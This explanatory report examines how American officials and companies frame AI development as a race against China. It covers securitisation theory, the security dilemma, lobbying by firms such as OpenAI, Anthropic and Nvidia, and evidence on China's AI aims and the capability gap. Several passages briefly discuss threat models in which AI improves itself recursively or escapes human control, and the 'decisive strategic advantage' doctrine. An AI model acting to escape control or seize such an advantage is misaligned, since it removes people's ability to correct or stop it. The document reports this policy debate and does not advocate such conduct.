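# The AI race with China: how treating a rival as a threat shapes national AI safety policy

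## What does it mean to treat AI as a race against a rival?

Since about 2017, American officials and technology companies have described the development of artificial intelligence as a race that the United States must win against China. Race framing treats AI development as a contest between nations that one side wins and the other loses, which is a stronger claim than the undisputed one that the two countries compete in AI. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race" and released in July 2025, sets "dominance in this global race" as its main goal and likens the effort to the space race (Arbel and Tokson, 2026, *The AI Race Isn’t Real*). When a reporter asked President Trump in September 2026 whether the industry should slow down or accept regulation, he answered that America was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays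 the need to check AI development*).

Much of the competition concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which lets a developer copy some of the abilities of a competitor's model without seeing its code. Export controls are legal limits on selling or providing goods and technology to foreign buyers. In AI, they apply mainly to the advanced chips that developers need to train and run large models.

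### Three contests under one word

People who talk about "the AI race" may mean an arms race, a competition for markets, or a race to build a machine smarter than any human, and winning would mean something different in each case.

In an arms race, states try to have stronger armed forces than their rivals. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, had this contest in mind when he ordered the military to adopt AI widely and said that "speed wins". The law professors Arbel and Tokson object that such a contest has no end. Weapons invented in one country spread to others able to build them, so a lead gives only a temporary advantage on the battlefield. A state could win for good only by conquering its competitor, destroying its capacity for research, or threatening it with annihilation, and few people who talk of winning the race say they want any of these. This is a good objection to the idea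 of winning, but a weaker one to the wish to keep up, because a temporary advantage still matters if a war breaks out while it lasts.

The competition for markets is about sales, investment and technical standards. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, observes that Washington publicly describes its race with China as economic and technological. A lasting victory is hard to picture here too, because AI products have few network effects (the advantage a telephone network or a social media site gains from each new user), customers switch between models easily, and ideas spread. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 and disclosed little about how it worked. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1. Arbel and Tokson take this as evidence that a leader's progress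 can help its competitors advance by showing them which approach is worth funding. They also name exceptions in stealth aircraft and in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique for printing the finest computer chips. A few producers have kept their lead in these fields for decades because it rests on factories, capital and know-how that nobody can copy from a paper. A country might therefore hold a durable lead in chips while its lead in models comes and goes.

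Only the race to AGI or superintelligence has a plausible finishing line. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as people; superintelligence is AI far more capable than people. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) use "dominance doctrine" for the belief that whoever gets there first will overpower everyone else. Believers expect AI systems to take over AI research, so that progress compounds and even a small lead widens until nobody can close it. The leader would then use its AI to develop weapons, including missile defences and cyberattacks that could disable a rival's nuclear forces. This would let it neutralise its opponents with little harm to itself, a position believers call a decisive strategic advantage.

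People dispute every step of this doctrine. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns, with chips and electricity limiting progress, and they note that many Chinese nuclear systems are not connected to networks that an AI could attack. The doctrine also assumes that the winner will be able to control what it has built, which its supporters seldom argue for at length. Those who expect loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, agree with most of the forecast but draw the opposite lesson, because they think the country that gets there first will lose along with everyone else. Amadori and colleagues describe another camp, which expects AI to automate a great deal of work without overturning the military balance.

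The comparison with the space race thus assumes a finish line, which the pursuit of superintelligence may have but competition over markets and weapons does not. Rivalry between states is also only part of the pressure on developers. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two essentially unregulated races, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers. The companies would keep competing even if China dropped out.

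### Securitisation

Race framing gets much of its force from treating AI competition like a war, which could end a state if lost, rather than a contest for a market. Political scientists call this securitisation, which means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that an audience accepts measures outside normal politics. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, which treats "security" as something people do with words, as a couple marry by saying "I do". Traffic kills far more people each year than terrorism, as Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) points out. Yet governments handle road deaths through ordinary law and have used terrorism to justify mass surveillance and war.

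The theory breaks the process into parts, and a remark by Vice President J.D. Vance shows how they apply to AI. Vance warned that if America pauses AI development to work on safety, Americans could find themselves "all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

The *securitising actor* is the person who declares the threat, usually someone whose office gives the claim authority. Here it is the vice president. The *referent object* is whatever the speaker says is in danger and has a right to survive. Vance's "ourselves" refers to the American people and their freedom, which is much larger than the profits of American companies. The threat is AI controlled by the People's Republic of China. The *audience* is the people who must accept the claim before it can have any effect. Here that means voters, and the members of Congress who would have to pass any law that slowed development.

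The last part, the *exceptional measure*, fits less neatly. Buzan and his co-authors were thinking of governments that use force or take special powers, while Vance was arguing for government inaction. Arbel and Tokson complain that the race argument exempts AI from the cost-benefit analysis that governments apply to medicines, toxic chemicals and cars. That exemption is in a sense an exceptional measure, though a sceptic could reply that light regulation is an ordinary policy that politicians have supported in many industries without any talk of enslavement.

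Presenting something as a threat to survival is what the theory calls a securitising move, and it succeeds only if the audience agrees. On AI the agreement is partial. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, has argued that America must "outrace" China and not burden developers with European-style rules, and Chuck Schumer, who leads the Senate's Democrats, has warned that a country behind on AI "will fall behind everywhere". The view that falling behind is dangerous therefore has support in both parties, but there is less support for racing as the response. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies petitioned Washington to set up international means of deliberately slowing the technology if it starts to escape human control.

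A statement can be a securitising move and still be true. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) stress in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* that a successful move shows only that the speaker was persuasive, not how real the danger is. Some critics of securitisation theory add that certain dangers, such as climate change, deserve more emergency treatment than they have received. Judging whether Chinese AI is such a danger requires evidence about China, which an analysis of American speeches cannot provide.

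### The security dilemma

Two governments might end up racing even if neither wants to dominate the other. The American political scientist Robert Jervis explained in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. A state that builds a navy to protect its shipping, for example, can also use it to raid its neighbours' coasts. Because the neighbours have no higher authority to call on for help, they build ships too.

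Jervis found a small example of the problem in a British army memo of 1903. Britain and Russia were each considering a railway towards Seistan, a region near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, and the memo's author worked through what would happen.

| | Russia does not build | Russia builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Britain does not build** | (the memo leaves this out) | Russia gains an "offensive advantage" |
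| **Britain builds** | Britain gains a "defensive advantage" | The advantages cancel out, and both have spent the money |

The author concluded that Britain should build. Two features of the memo recur in later arms races. The author treated a British railway as defensive and a Russian one as offensive, although both would carry troops to the same place. The author also left out the possibility that neither side would build, an omission that Jervis said strongly biased the analysis.

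Alvin Wang Graylin, a critic of race framing, described the usual American reasoning about AI in similar terms on the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*: "if we slow down, China won't, and they're going to win the race." This reasoning also leaves out the case in which both countries slow down. Its proponents can defend the omission on the grounds that a mutual slowdown may be unachievable. A promise to slow down is worth little if neither government can check what the other is doing in its data centres, and even a sincere leader cannot bind a successor.

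Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends above all on how much a state would lose if its rival cheated. A state that could survive a rival's surprise has time to wait and see, while one that could not must treat the first ambiguous sign as an attack. His example is the American debate over whether to rush the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had enough margin to stay safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead. Supporters thought that if the Russians had the weapon first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". AI policy is divided in the same way. People who believe the first superintelligence will settle everything must regard second place as ruin and will find almost any precaution too slow, while those who expect leads to be short and partial can be more patient.

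Arbel and Tokson suspect that framing AI as a race creates the dilemma it describes, because each side's spending gives the other more evidence that the contest is real. This is plausible if the rival is mainly afraid, but some rivals are also ambitious. Before the First World War, Britain complained that Germany was building its fleet as a weapon against her. Jervis judged that the British were right about this but overlooked how far their own navy threatened German trade and colonies.

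### Safety and national security

AI safety covers accidents, misuse and loss of control, while national security covers harm by adversaries, such as hostile states and terrorist groups. Politicians often use the two terms interchangeably. A hospital system that recommends a fatal dose is a safety failure, even though no adversary is involved. National security problems can also come from systems that work as intended, such as an enemy drone that hits its target.

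The two categories overlap where an adversary could misuse a model. If a frontier model can guide an amateur through making a pathogen, or find a way into a power grid's control systems, the danger and its remedy belong to both. Pre-release testing, which checks a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before a company makes it available, can reveal such an ability whichever worry prompted the test. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give further examples of measures that a government might take for selfish reasons and that would protect everyone. The government could require developers to limit what their models can do in biology, or require closer screening of orders for synthetic DNA. It could also make companies guard their models' parameters against Chinese theft, which would keep the parameters from terrorists too. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite the precedent of the United States, which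 ended its biological weapons programme partly to keep such weapons from spreading to its adversaries, and so made the whole world safer from biological attack.

At other points the two aims conflict. A government that wants military AI quickly may field systems that its engineers do not fully understand. Hegseth openly accepted that trade-off when he said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the match between what an AI system does and what people want from it. In the extreme case that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells consider, a state might bomb a rival's data centres to stop it from reaching a decisive system first. Shared vocabulary hides such differences. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) compared how the United States, the European Union and China treat AI as a security matter. It found that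 they agreed on words such as "safety", "risk" and "accountability", but that this agreement did not carry over into their regulation.

### Fewer rules or more checks

A belief that AI bears on national survival can push policy in opposite directions, depending on whether the speaker fears the rival or the technology. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found both kinds of language when they coded 25 American texts on AI from government, technical bodies and the press. A 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body created to advise the president and Congress, mentioned China 696 times. Military themes made up 10.7 per cent of the coded passages in that report and regulation 3.3 per cent. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, military themes made up 1.6 per cent and regulation 20.3 per cent. The sample is small, and a commission on national security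 will naturally write about military matters, but the contrast shows how far official documents on AI can differ in the concerns they emphasise.

Fear of a rival tends to make governments remove rules. WRTV's *Trump delays AI order signing, cites concern over US tech edge* (2026) reported that in May 2026 Trump called off the signing of an executive order on AI a few hours before the ceremony, saying that America was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". The best argument for this position is also about safety. Trump has argued that winning would help to deal with the risks of AI, and some believers in the dominance doctrine have developed this idea into a plan. They think democracies should get far enough ahead to offer China a settlement from a position of strength, with rules against the spread of dangerous systems. The plan works only if the leading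 side is willing to give up some of its lead to be cautious when the time comes.

Fear of the technology tends to lead to more checks on it, and people can have that fear without feeling any warmth towards China. Axios reported that in July 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for "mandatory safety testing" and, in the same proposal, for tighter controls on the chips and distillation techniques that help China build powerful open-weight models. In September Amodei said that the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up. The next day, Trump gave his answer about winning.

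## Where did the idea of a race with China come from?

In 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. American fears of losing an AI race began that year, according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a history by the journalist Yi-Ling Liu published in Transformer. The defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS responded with a sponsored article in *The Atlantic* that described a technological contest at least as consequential as the space race.

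The plan was partly an admission that China was behind. *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) notes that the plan listed a lack of "high-end chips" as one reason, and that the industry ministry followed it with performance targets for Chinese chips to meet by 2020. But the government also said it intended to lead, so the Americans who took notice were right to see a competition of some kind. They added the comparison with the space race, in which only one country could come first.

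### From Facebook to the Pentagon

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, made the argument to the Senate in 2018. He was testifying after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had harvested data on millions of Facebook users. He warned of "a real strategic and competitive threat" from Chinese technology companies, and said that if America restricted innovation in areas like facial recognition, it would fall behind competitors who worked under different rules. Two years earlier he had jogged around Tiananmen Square, which Transformer describes as a stunt to court the Chinese government.

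The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, found that industry and national security figures had used the argument about a race with China to oppose competition law and data privacy rules. The argument is therefore older than the debate about frontier models, and in public it was first used to protect companies such as Facebook from ordinary regulation. An early version about AGI circulated in private. According to a *New Yorker* report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official eventually concluded that the story was "just being used as a sales pitch".

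The idea of an AI race drew criticism almost from the start. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), drawing on a 2018 paper by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, warned that a race, "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality", would make technical precautions and cooperation between research groups less likely.

Defence companies used China to argue for spending. Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times more on AI than the United States. Alex Karp, chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, said that if the United States did not "own AI", China and Russia would. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. In those years Scale won a $249 million contract, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

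The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence gave the race official standing in its 2021 final report. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and many of its members came from industry. Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* quotes the commission's forecast that without action the United States would "likely lose its leadership position in AI to China" within a decade. The commissioners warned that America would adopt AI too slowly to fight a modern adversary, and complained that the government "still operates at human speed, not machine speed". They wanted a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the military and commercial suppliers, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment.

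### AGI becomes the finish line

The belief that AGI would settle the contest with China came from people who were worried about AI itself. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo traces part of it to the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote about decisive strategic advantage well before ChatGPT and without great-power rivalry in mind. Researchers who feared the misuse of advanced AI then proposed controlling access to computing power, since chips are easier to restrict than ideas. At first they worried about any malicious user. Around 2021 and 2022, in Triolo's account, they narrowed their focus to China, which they saw as an authoritarian state that might misuse AI or reach AGI first.

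Some people from these circles went into government. *WIRED* traced the key work on the October 2022 chip export controls to several officials who had overlapped at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington think tank, and at the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had studied existential risk at Bostrom's institute in Oxford and worked for Schmidt's commission.

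After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, three ideas spread among officials, which Transformer identifies as "short timelines", "fast takeoffs" and "decisive strategic advantage". They make a much stronger case for racing together than alone. If AGI is close, there is little time for diplomacy. If it will arrive suddenly, a government cannot wait until it sees a rival getting close. And if the first country to have it will dominate for good, delaying the rival by even a few months could decide which country that is. In January 2025, Axios reported that President Biden's senior staff had raised concerns about ethics, misinformation and lost jobs in background conversations with its reporters, but had been blunt that they weighed every move "to keep China from beating us to the AI punch". Biden himself said in his farewell address that month that "America — not China — must lead the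 world" in developing AI, a line that *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites among examples of race language from both parties.

The evidence that AGI drove policy is stronger for the later Biden years than for the early ones. The October 2022 controls were issued a month before ChatGPT came out, and Triolo himself notes that the official justifications concerned military uses, such as modeling weapons on supercomputers. Officials may have had AGI in mind too, but a government could have imposed the same controls on military grounds alone.

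### Two essays and a Manhattan Project

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series "Situational Awareness". He argued that superintelligence would be a decisive strategic technology, that the Chinese Communist Party would eventually realize this, and that "the free world's very survival" was at stake. He wanted America to spend a trillion dollars on computing and energy.

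Aschenbrenner also defended racing on safety grounds, an argument that *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) sets out and criticises. He expected the most dangerous period to come when AI systems began to improve themselves rapidly. A country only weeks ahead of its rival would risk losing its lead if it paused then, he argued, while one with "a healthy lead" could use some of that time to make its systems safe. Such a lead would also let Washington negotiate and oversee an international safety regime.

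Rendall and colleagues object that the plan needs China to do nothing while America approaches superintelligence, although a Chinese government that believed Aschenbrenner's forecast would have reason to attack before it came true. America would then have to intimidate Beijing into accepting the safety regime, or disarm it without unacceptable losses. The plan also assumes that an American government would still want a safety regime once it was winning, and that no American leader would turn such power on the country's own citizens. These gaps are serious, but Aschenbrenner has a point that a developer has less room to be careful when a competitor is close behind. His critics would reply that having fewer competitors in the race would also create that room.

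Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a version of the race led by an alliance of democracies in his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". He called it an "entente strategy" and credited the idea to a draft from RAND, a policy research organisation. The democracies would develop AI quickly and deny their rivals key chips. They would then offer the economic benefits of AI as an incentive and use a superior, AI-equipped military as pressure, until authoritarian states found it better to accept the democracies' terms than to keep competing.

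Seven years earlier, Amodei had warned that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". Triolo treats Amodei's later position as a reversal. It is certainly a change of emphasis, but the two positions are compatible if Amodei came to think that a race was unavoidable and that the remaining choice was who would lead it.

A month after Amodei's essay, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended in its annual report "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. Altman had told intelligence officials in 2017 that China already had such a program. In 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China that they saw no sign of a major Chinese investment in one.

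### From AGI to the American technology stack

The day after attending Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Wang ran a full-page advertisement in the *Washington Post* telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". DeepSeek had released its reasoning model R1 on inauguration day. Within days, Chuck Schumer told the Senate that people were calling R1 AI's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked America in 1957 (Liu and Widder, 2026, *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*). David Sacks, the White House official in charge of AI, said that R1 proved Trump right to have revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which he said had "hamstrung American AI companies".

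The new administration kept talking about a race but dropped much of the theory behind it. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Officials then needed a definition of winning that didn't depend on AGI. Sacks said winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack", meaning the chips, data centres, models and software that an AI service needs. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens with a similar idea, quoted by Arbel and Tokson: "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards".

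This change turned wanting to win from a reason to restrict chip sales to China into a reason to allow them. In a race to AGI, selling China advanced chips helps it reach AGI sooner. In a contest over whose technology the world uses, the same sale can count as a gain for the US, because the buyer comes to depend on an American supplier and has less reason to develop an alternative. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* compares the economic contest to a race to secure oil rather than one to build nuclear weapons.

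Both meanings of "race" came up at a September 2025 event, which Axios reported in *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025). Amodei said that selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, agreed that the government should control the most advanced chips, but also saw an opportunity to spread a stack "based on American technology" around the world.

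Commercial pressure helps explain the shift. Phenomenal World (2025) argues that American technology companies had reached the limit of what they could earn under hardware controls and were looking for markets abroad. It also gives a strategic reason, which is that the controls may have encouraged Chinese innovation at least as much as they contained it.

The older meaning has survived, especially in Congress. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, told a hearing described in AEI's *AI competition with China continues to heat up* that America must keep "a decisive lead" in a technology that is already changing how it fights wars. Since September 2026, the White House has further complicated the vocabulary by using "superintelligence" as a name for AI in general, as Liu and Widder mention. An official who uses the word now may not mean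 machines far more capable than people.

### Which companies pressed the story

The most direct study of the industry's part is "When the Chips Are Down", an April 2026 working paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. It traces how technology companies and investors used the race with China to press for policies including export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. Its evidence is largely public: testimony, advertisements, essays, submissions to government, and the money and jobs that connect companies to officials. Liu's history in Transformer draws heavily on the paper.

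Matching what each company said about China with what it asked for gives the following pattern.

| Company | What it said about China | What it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Meta (Facebook) | Restricting American innovation would let Chinese competitors pull ahead | Lighter regulation |
| Scale AI and Palantir | China is outspending America, or will own AI if America does not | More military spending on AI |
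| Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm | Chinese dominance is the greatest risk from AI | Fewer safety rules |
| OpenAI | Democratic AI must prevail over the Communist Party's | Faster data centre construction, more government use of AI, looser copyright rules |
| Anthropic | China could surpass America if it builds powerful AI first | Tighter chip controls |
| Nvidia, a chipmaker | America wins by sharing its technology with the world | Looser chip controls |

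The pattern is suggestive because every company wanted something that would help its business. Even Anthropic, which presents its position as a matter of safety and democracy, gains if its Chinese competitors have fewer chips. In the last two rows, Anthropic and Nvidia both appealed to winning but drew opposite conclusions about chips, which shows that the idea of a race determines little by itself.

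The most concentrated example is OpenAI's March 2025 submission to the government on the coming AI Action Plan, which mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every policy proposal, including the request to loosen copyright restrictions on training data. Security concerns alone don't easily explain this, because copyright law has no obvious link to national survival, although American models could suffer if Chinese developers train on everything and American ones may not. Counting mentions of China can't show whether OpenAI was making that argument or a sales pitch, and any company writing to an administration that already talked about beating China had reason to use its vocabulary. Comparing the submission with what OpenAI told European governments in the same months would be a better test.

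Money also connects the people who promoted the idea of a race to the officials who heard it. On the hawkish and commercial side, Schmidt funds the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that continued the themes of his commission. Sacks had invested in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI. Krishnan was a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios, another of Trump's senior technology appointees, was a managing director at Scale AI. Vice President Vance once worked for the investor Peter Thiel, a co-founder of Palantir, who gave $15 million to support Vance's 2022 Senate campaign. Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, as did Altman and Karp personally.

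The central funder on the safety-minded side is Open Philanthropy, a foundation focused on global catastrophic risks and funded by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The foundation funded CSET, RAND and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies during Biden's presidency. It once gave OpenAI $30 million, and Moskovitz was an early backer of Anthropic. Transformer discloses that the foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is its primary funder and also supports the centre where Liu is a resident journalist. Hashim, her co-author on the paper, edits Transformer.

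The foundation that funded some of the case for containing China also funds one of that case's sharpest critics. This is some evidence that its grants do not dictate conclusions, though outsiders can't know which articles a publication decided against. The ties on both sides are clearer evidence of access than of influence. Biden's officials adopted policies that Anthropic liked, and Trump's adopted ones that Nvidia liked. The companies may have persuaded the officials, or each administration may have hired and listened to people who already agreed with it.

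### Sincere belief and commercial interest

Rendall and colleagues think that some promoters of the race believe in it and that others may be deliberately inflating the threat. They compare the technology industry to earlier groups that had privileged information, stood to gain from confrontation, and exaggerated foreign dangers. Edelman, a guest on the June 2026 Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI race*, said that people on both sides "absolutely see this as a race", though Edelman doubted that competition drives most American policy.

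Some of the evidence that the concern about China is sincere comes from people with little commercial stake in it. Moolenaar, a member of Congress, does not run an AI company, and he could worry about AI because of Chinese military modernisation without being lobbied. The Biden officials who talked to Axios were, if anything, more emphatic about China in private than in public, whereas people who use a story only as cover would tend to drop it in private. But those officials were still talking to reporters, even if on background, so minutes and internal memos would be stronger evidence.

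The case that commercial interest drove talk of a race with China rests on how well the argument works on policymakers. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, describes an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The investor Marc Andreessen has said that policymakers who favour regulating AI change their tone when he brings up China, according to Responsible Statecraft. Lobbyists would mention China to such an audience whether or not they believed the argument, so its popularity is better evidence of what persuades policymakers than of what lobbyists believe.

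A company that believes in the race should sometimes support measures that hurt its own business. Amodei's July 2026 proposal for mandatory safety testing would have burdened Anthropic, and his call in September for the industry to slow down would have hurt it more. These are better evidence of belief than his support for chip controls, although a large company can sometimes bear new rules more easily than its smaller competitors. Nvidia's position has required no comparable sacrifice, since its account of how America wins involves selling more Nvidia chips. The same test applies to governments. Rendall and colleagues point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on powerful chips, which is odd behaviour for a state convinced that it is in a race for survival.

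Personal investments are harder to interpret. Shortly after publishing "Situational Awareness", Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund, now reported to manage more than $1.5 billion, that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. He stands to profit if others accept his forecast, but he has also staked his career on it. His investments suggest that he really expects enormous spending on AI, but they aren't evidence of his views on China, because the fund would profit equally from a race among American companies.

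"The Most Dangerous Fiction" (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) concludes that the story of China racing America to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote in The Wire China that the contest for AGI is instead "being run between U.S. companies", with Chinese AGI as the justification. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the fiction dangerous because it could come true if Beijing comes to believe that America is seeking permanent dominance and responds in kind.

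His evidence about who told the story is strong, but the story could still be true, since Americans would also be the ones raising the alarm if China were quietly racing. Whether it is true depends on what China's government and companies are doing.

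## Is China racing, and how does it treat AI safety?

China competes with the United States in AI, and its government has said since 2017 that it wants to lead the world in the technology. There is much less evidence that China is racing to AGI. Its main AI policy, the AI+ Initiative, promotes the use of AI in factories, hospitals, schools and government services. Alvin Wang Graylin told the Council on Foreign Relations that the plan aims for use across 70 per cent of industry and later 90 per cent, with government incentives for adoption. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at Brookings, said on the think tank's podcast that the Chinese are "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that they expect AI to transform the economy, much as computers and the internet did, but AGI is not their overriding goal.

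### Is the goal AGI?

Graylin puts Chinese spending on AI at $50 billion to $80 billion a year and American spending at over a trillion. Chan gives a trillion dollars as the American estimate for 2027, so Graylin's American figure may be a little early, but American companies are spending many times more by either estimate.

Low spending is weak evidence of low ambition, though, because American export controls limit how many advanced chips Chinese companies can buy. A government that wanted AGI but could not get the chips might spend about as much as one that did not want it. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) attributes the direction Chinese developers have taken to both the constraints on the industry and Beijing's own priorities.

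How China uses its chips is better evidence of whether it is racing to build AGI. A government that believed building AGI first would be decisive would presumably pool its scarce chips in one project. But Graylin counts ten or twelve Chinese developers near the frontier and a few dozen smaller ones, all competing with each other. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts America's three leading companies with China's "rotating cast of dozens". One of the newest entrants is a food delivery company, which used 50,000 Huawei chips to train a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. Graylin thinks the model began as the founder's side project. A government running a single national project would probably not have left that many chips to a delivery company.

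DeepSeek was not a state project either. It grew out of a hedge fund called High-Flyer, whose founder, Liang Wenfeng, turned to AI after the government restricted the kind of computerised trading the fund did. According to Graylin, Beijing hardly noticed the company until its models became famous.

DeepSeek, Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) and Alibaba have all named AGI as a goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has described superintelligence as the step after it. Graylin thinks that only one or two Chinese laboratories share the American outlook, and Chan says that founders who talk about AGI mostly put applications first. But a company can also move toward AGI without publicly making it a goal. Tencent's AI team said in November 2026 that it wanted to build a model much bigger than its current one and was investing heavily in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding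 successful attempts. Yicai Global's *Tencent's Hunyuan AI Aims to Develop Bigger Next-Gen Models* (2026) adds that the team did not intend to pursue leaderboard rankings.

Chinese officials have also begun to write about recursive self-improvement, the mechanism on which the American dominance doctrine depends. TC260, the standards committee that drafts China's AI safety guidance, says in the preface to its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) that AI has started to show signs of improving itself recursively. The committee asks whether the speed and direction of progress will exceed what humans can foresee and control. It treats self-improvement as a hazard, whereas Leopold Aschenbrenner treated it as both a hazard and a prize. Still, a government that expects AI to improve itself could later adopt the American conclusion that it must reach that point first.

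The best argument that China is racing doesn't depend on AGI. R. David Edelman, Chan's fellow guest at Brookings, thinks that the idea of a race is "more baked into the dynamic in China" than in the United States. He cites 5G as a precedent. The United States built its networks, but China had invested early in standards and manufacturing, and American security officials despaired at depending on hardware made elsewhere. On this view, the AI+ Initiative is a way of racing, because the country that puts AI into more of its economy gains more power from it than the country with the highest-scoring models. This is a good reason to take Chinese competition seriously, but a poor reason to expect a sudden and permanent defeat, since a country that is slow to adopt a technology can catch up.

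China is secretive, especially about its military, so its public plans are an imperfect guide to what it is doing. Its military programmes are evidence of an arms race, but an army can want better drones and cyberweapons without believing in superintelligence. A hidden AGI project would also need many chips and researchers, and the Chinese companies that have them are busy selling models to the public. The bigger uncertainty is whether China's aims will last. Graylin recounts that officials at first rebuked Liang for giving away such a good model, then let DeepSeek continue once they saw how well other countries received it. The government could change its mind about AGI just as quickly.

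### How far behind is China?

DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, convinced many Americans that the United States had lost its lead in AI. It wiped $1 trillion off American technology stocks, according to Gul. Business Today (2026) reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found that R1 briefly matched the best American system in February 2025 and that the gap between the two countries had since "effectively closed". Other measurements give different results, partly because they compare different things.

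One way to measure the gap between Chinese and American AI is to count the months between an American model's release and the release of a Chinese model of equal ability. The research group Epoch AI does this with an index of many benchmarks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) did it for DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI's counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), compared open-weight models with closed ones on cyber tasks, as reported in the newsletter Import AI (2026). In June 2026, David Sacks, who had by then left the White House, gave his own estimate while warning that too much regulation could make America lose its lead (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*).

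Another method compares test scores on a given date. Stanford and Bloomberg Intelligence both use it, and ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's figures. *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports the most recent comparison, which comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models.

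| Date | Comparison | American lead | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to December 2025 | Best models on a combined index | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 | Epoch AI |
| March 2026 | Best models in Stanford's AI Index | 2.7 per cent | Business Today |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields | About 8 months | CAISI |
| June 2026 | Best models, Bloomberg Intelligence | 6 per cent | ChinaTechNews.com |
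| June 2026 | Sacks's estimate | 6 to 9 months | Moriarty |
| July 2026 | Open-weight against closed models, narrow cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months | Import AI |
| 8 December 2026 | Best models on the Artificial Analysis index | 18 points (65 against 47) | Huxiu |

The percentages are the least informative of these figures, because two models that both score above 90% on a test are less than 10 points apart even if one can do work that the other cannot.

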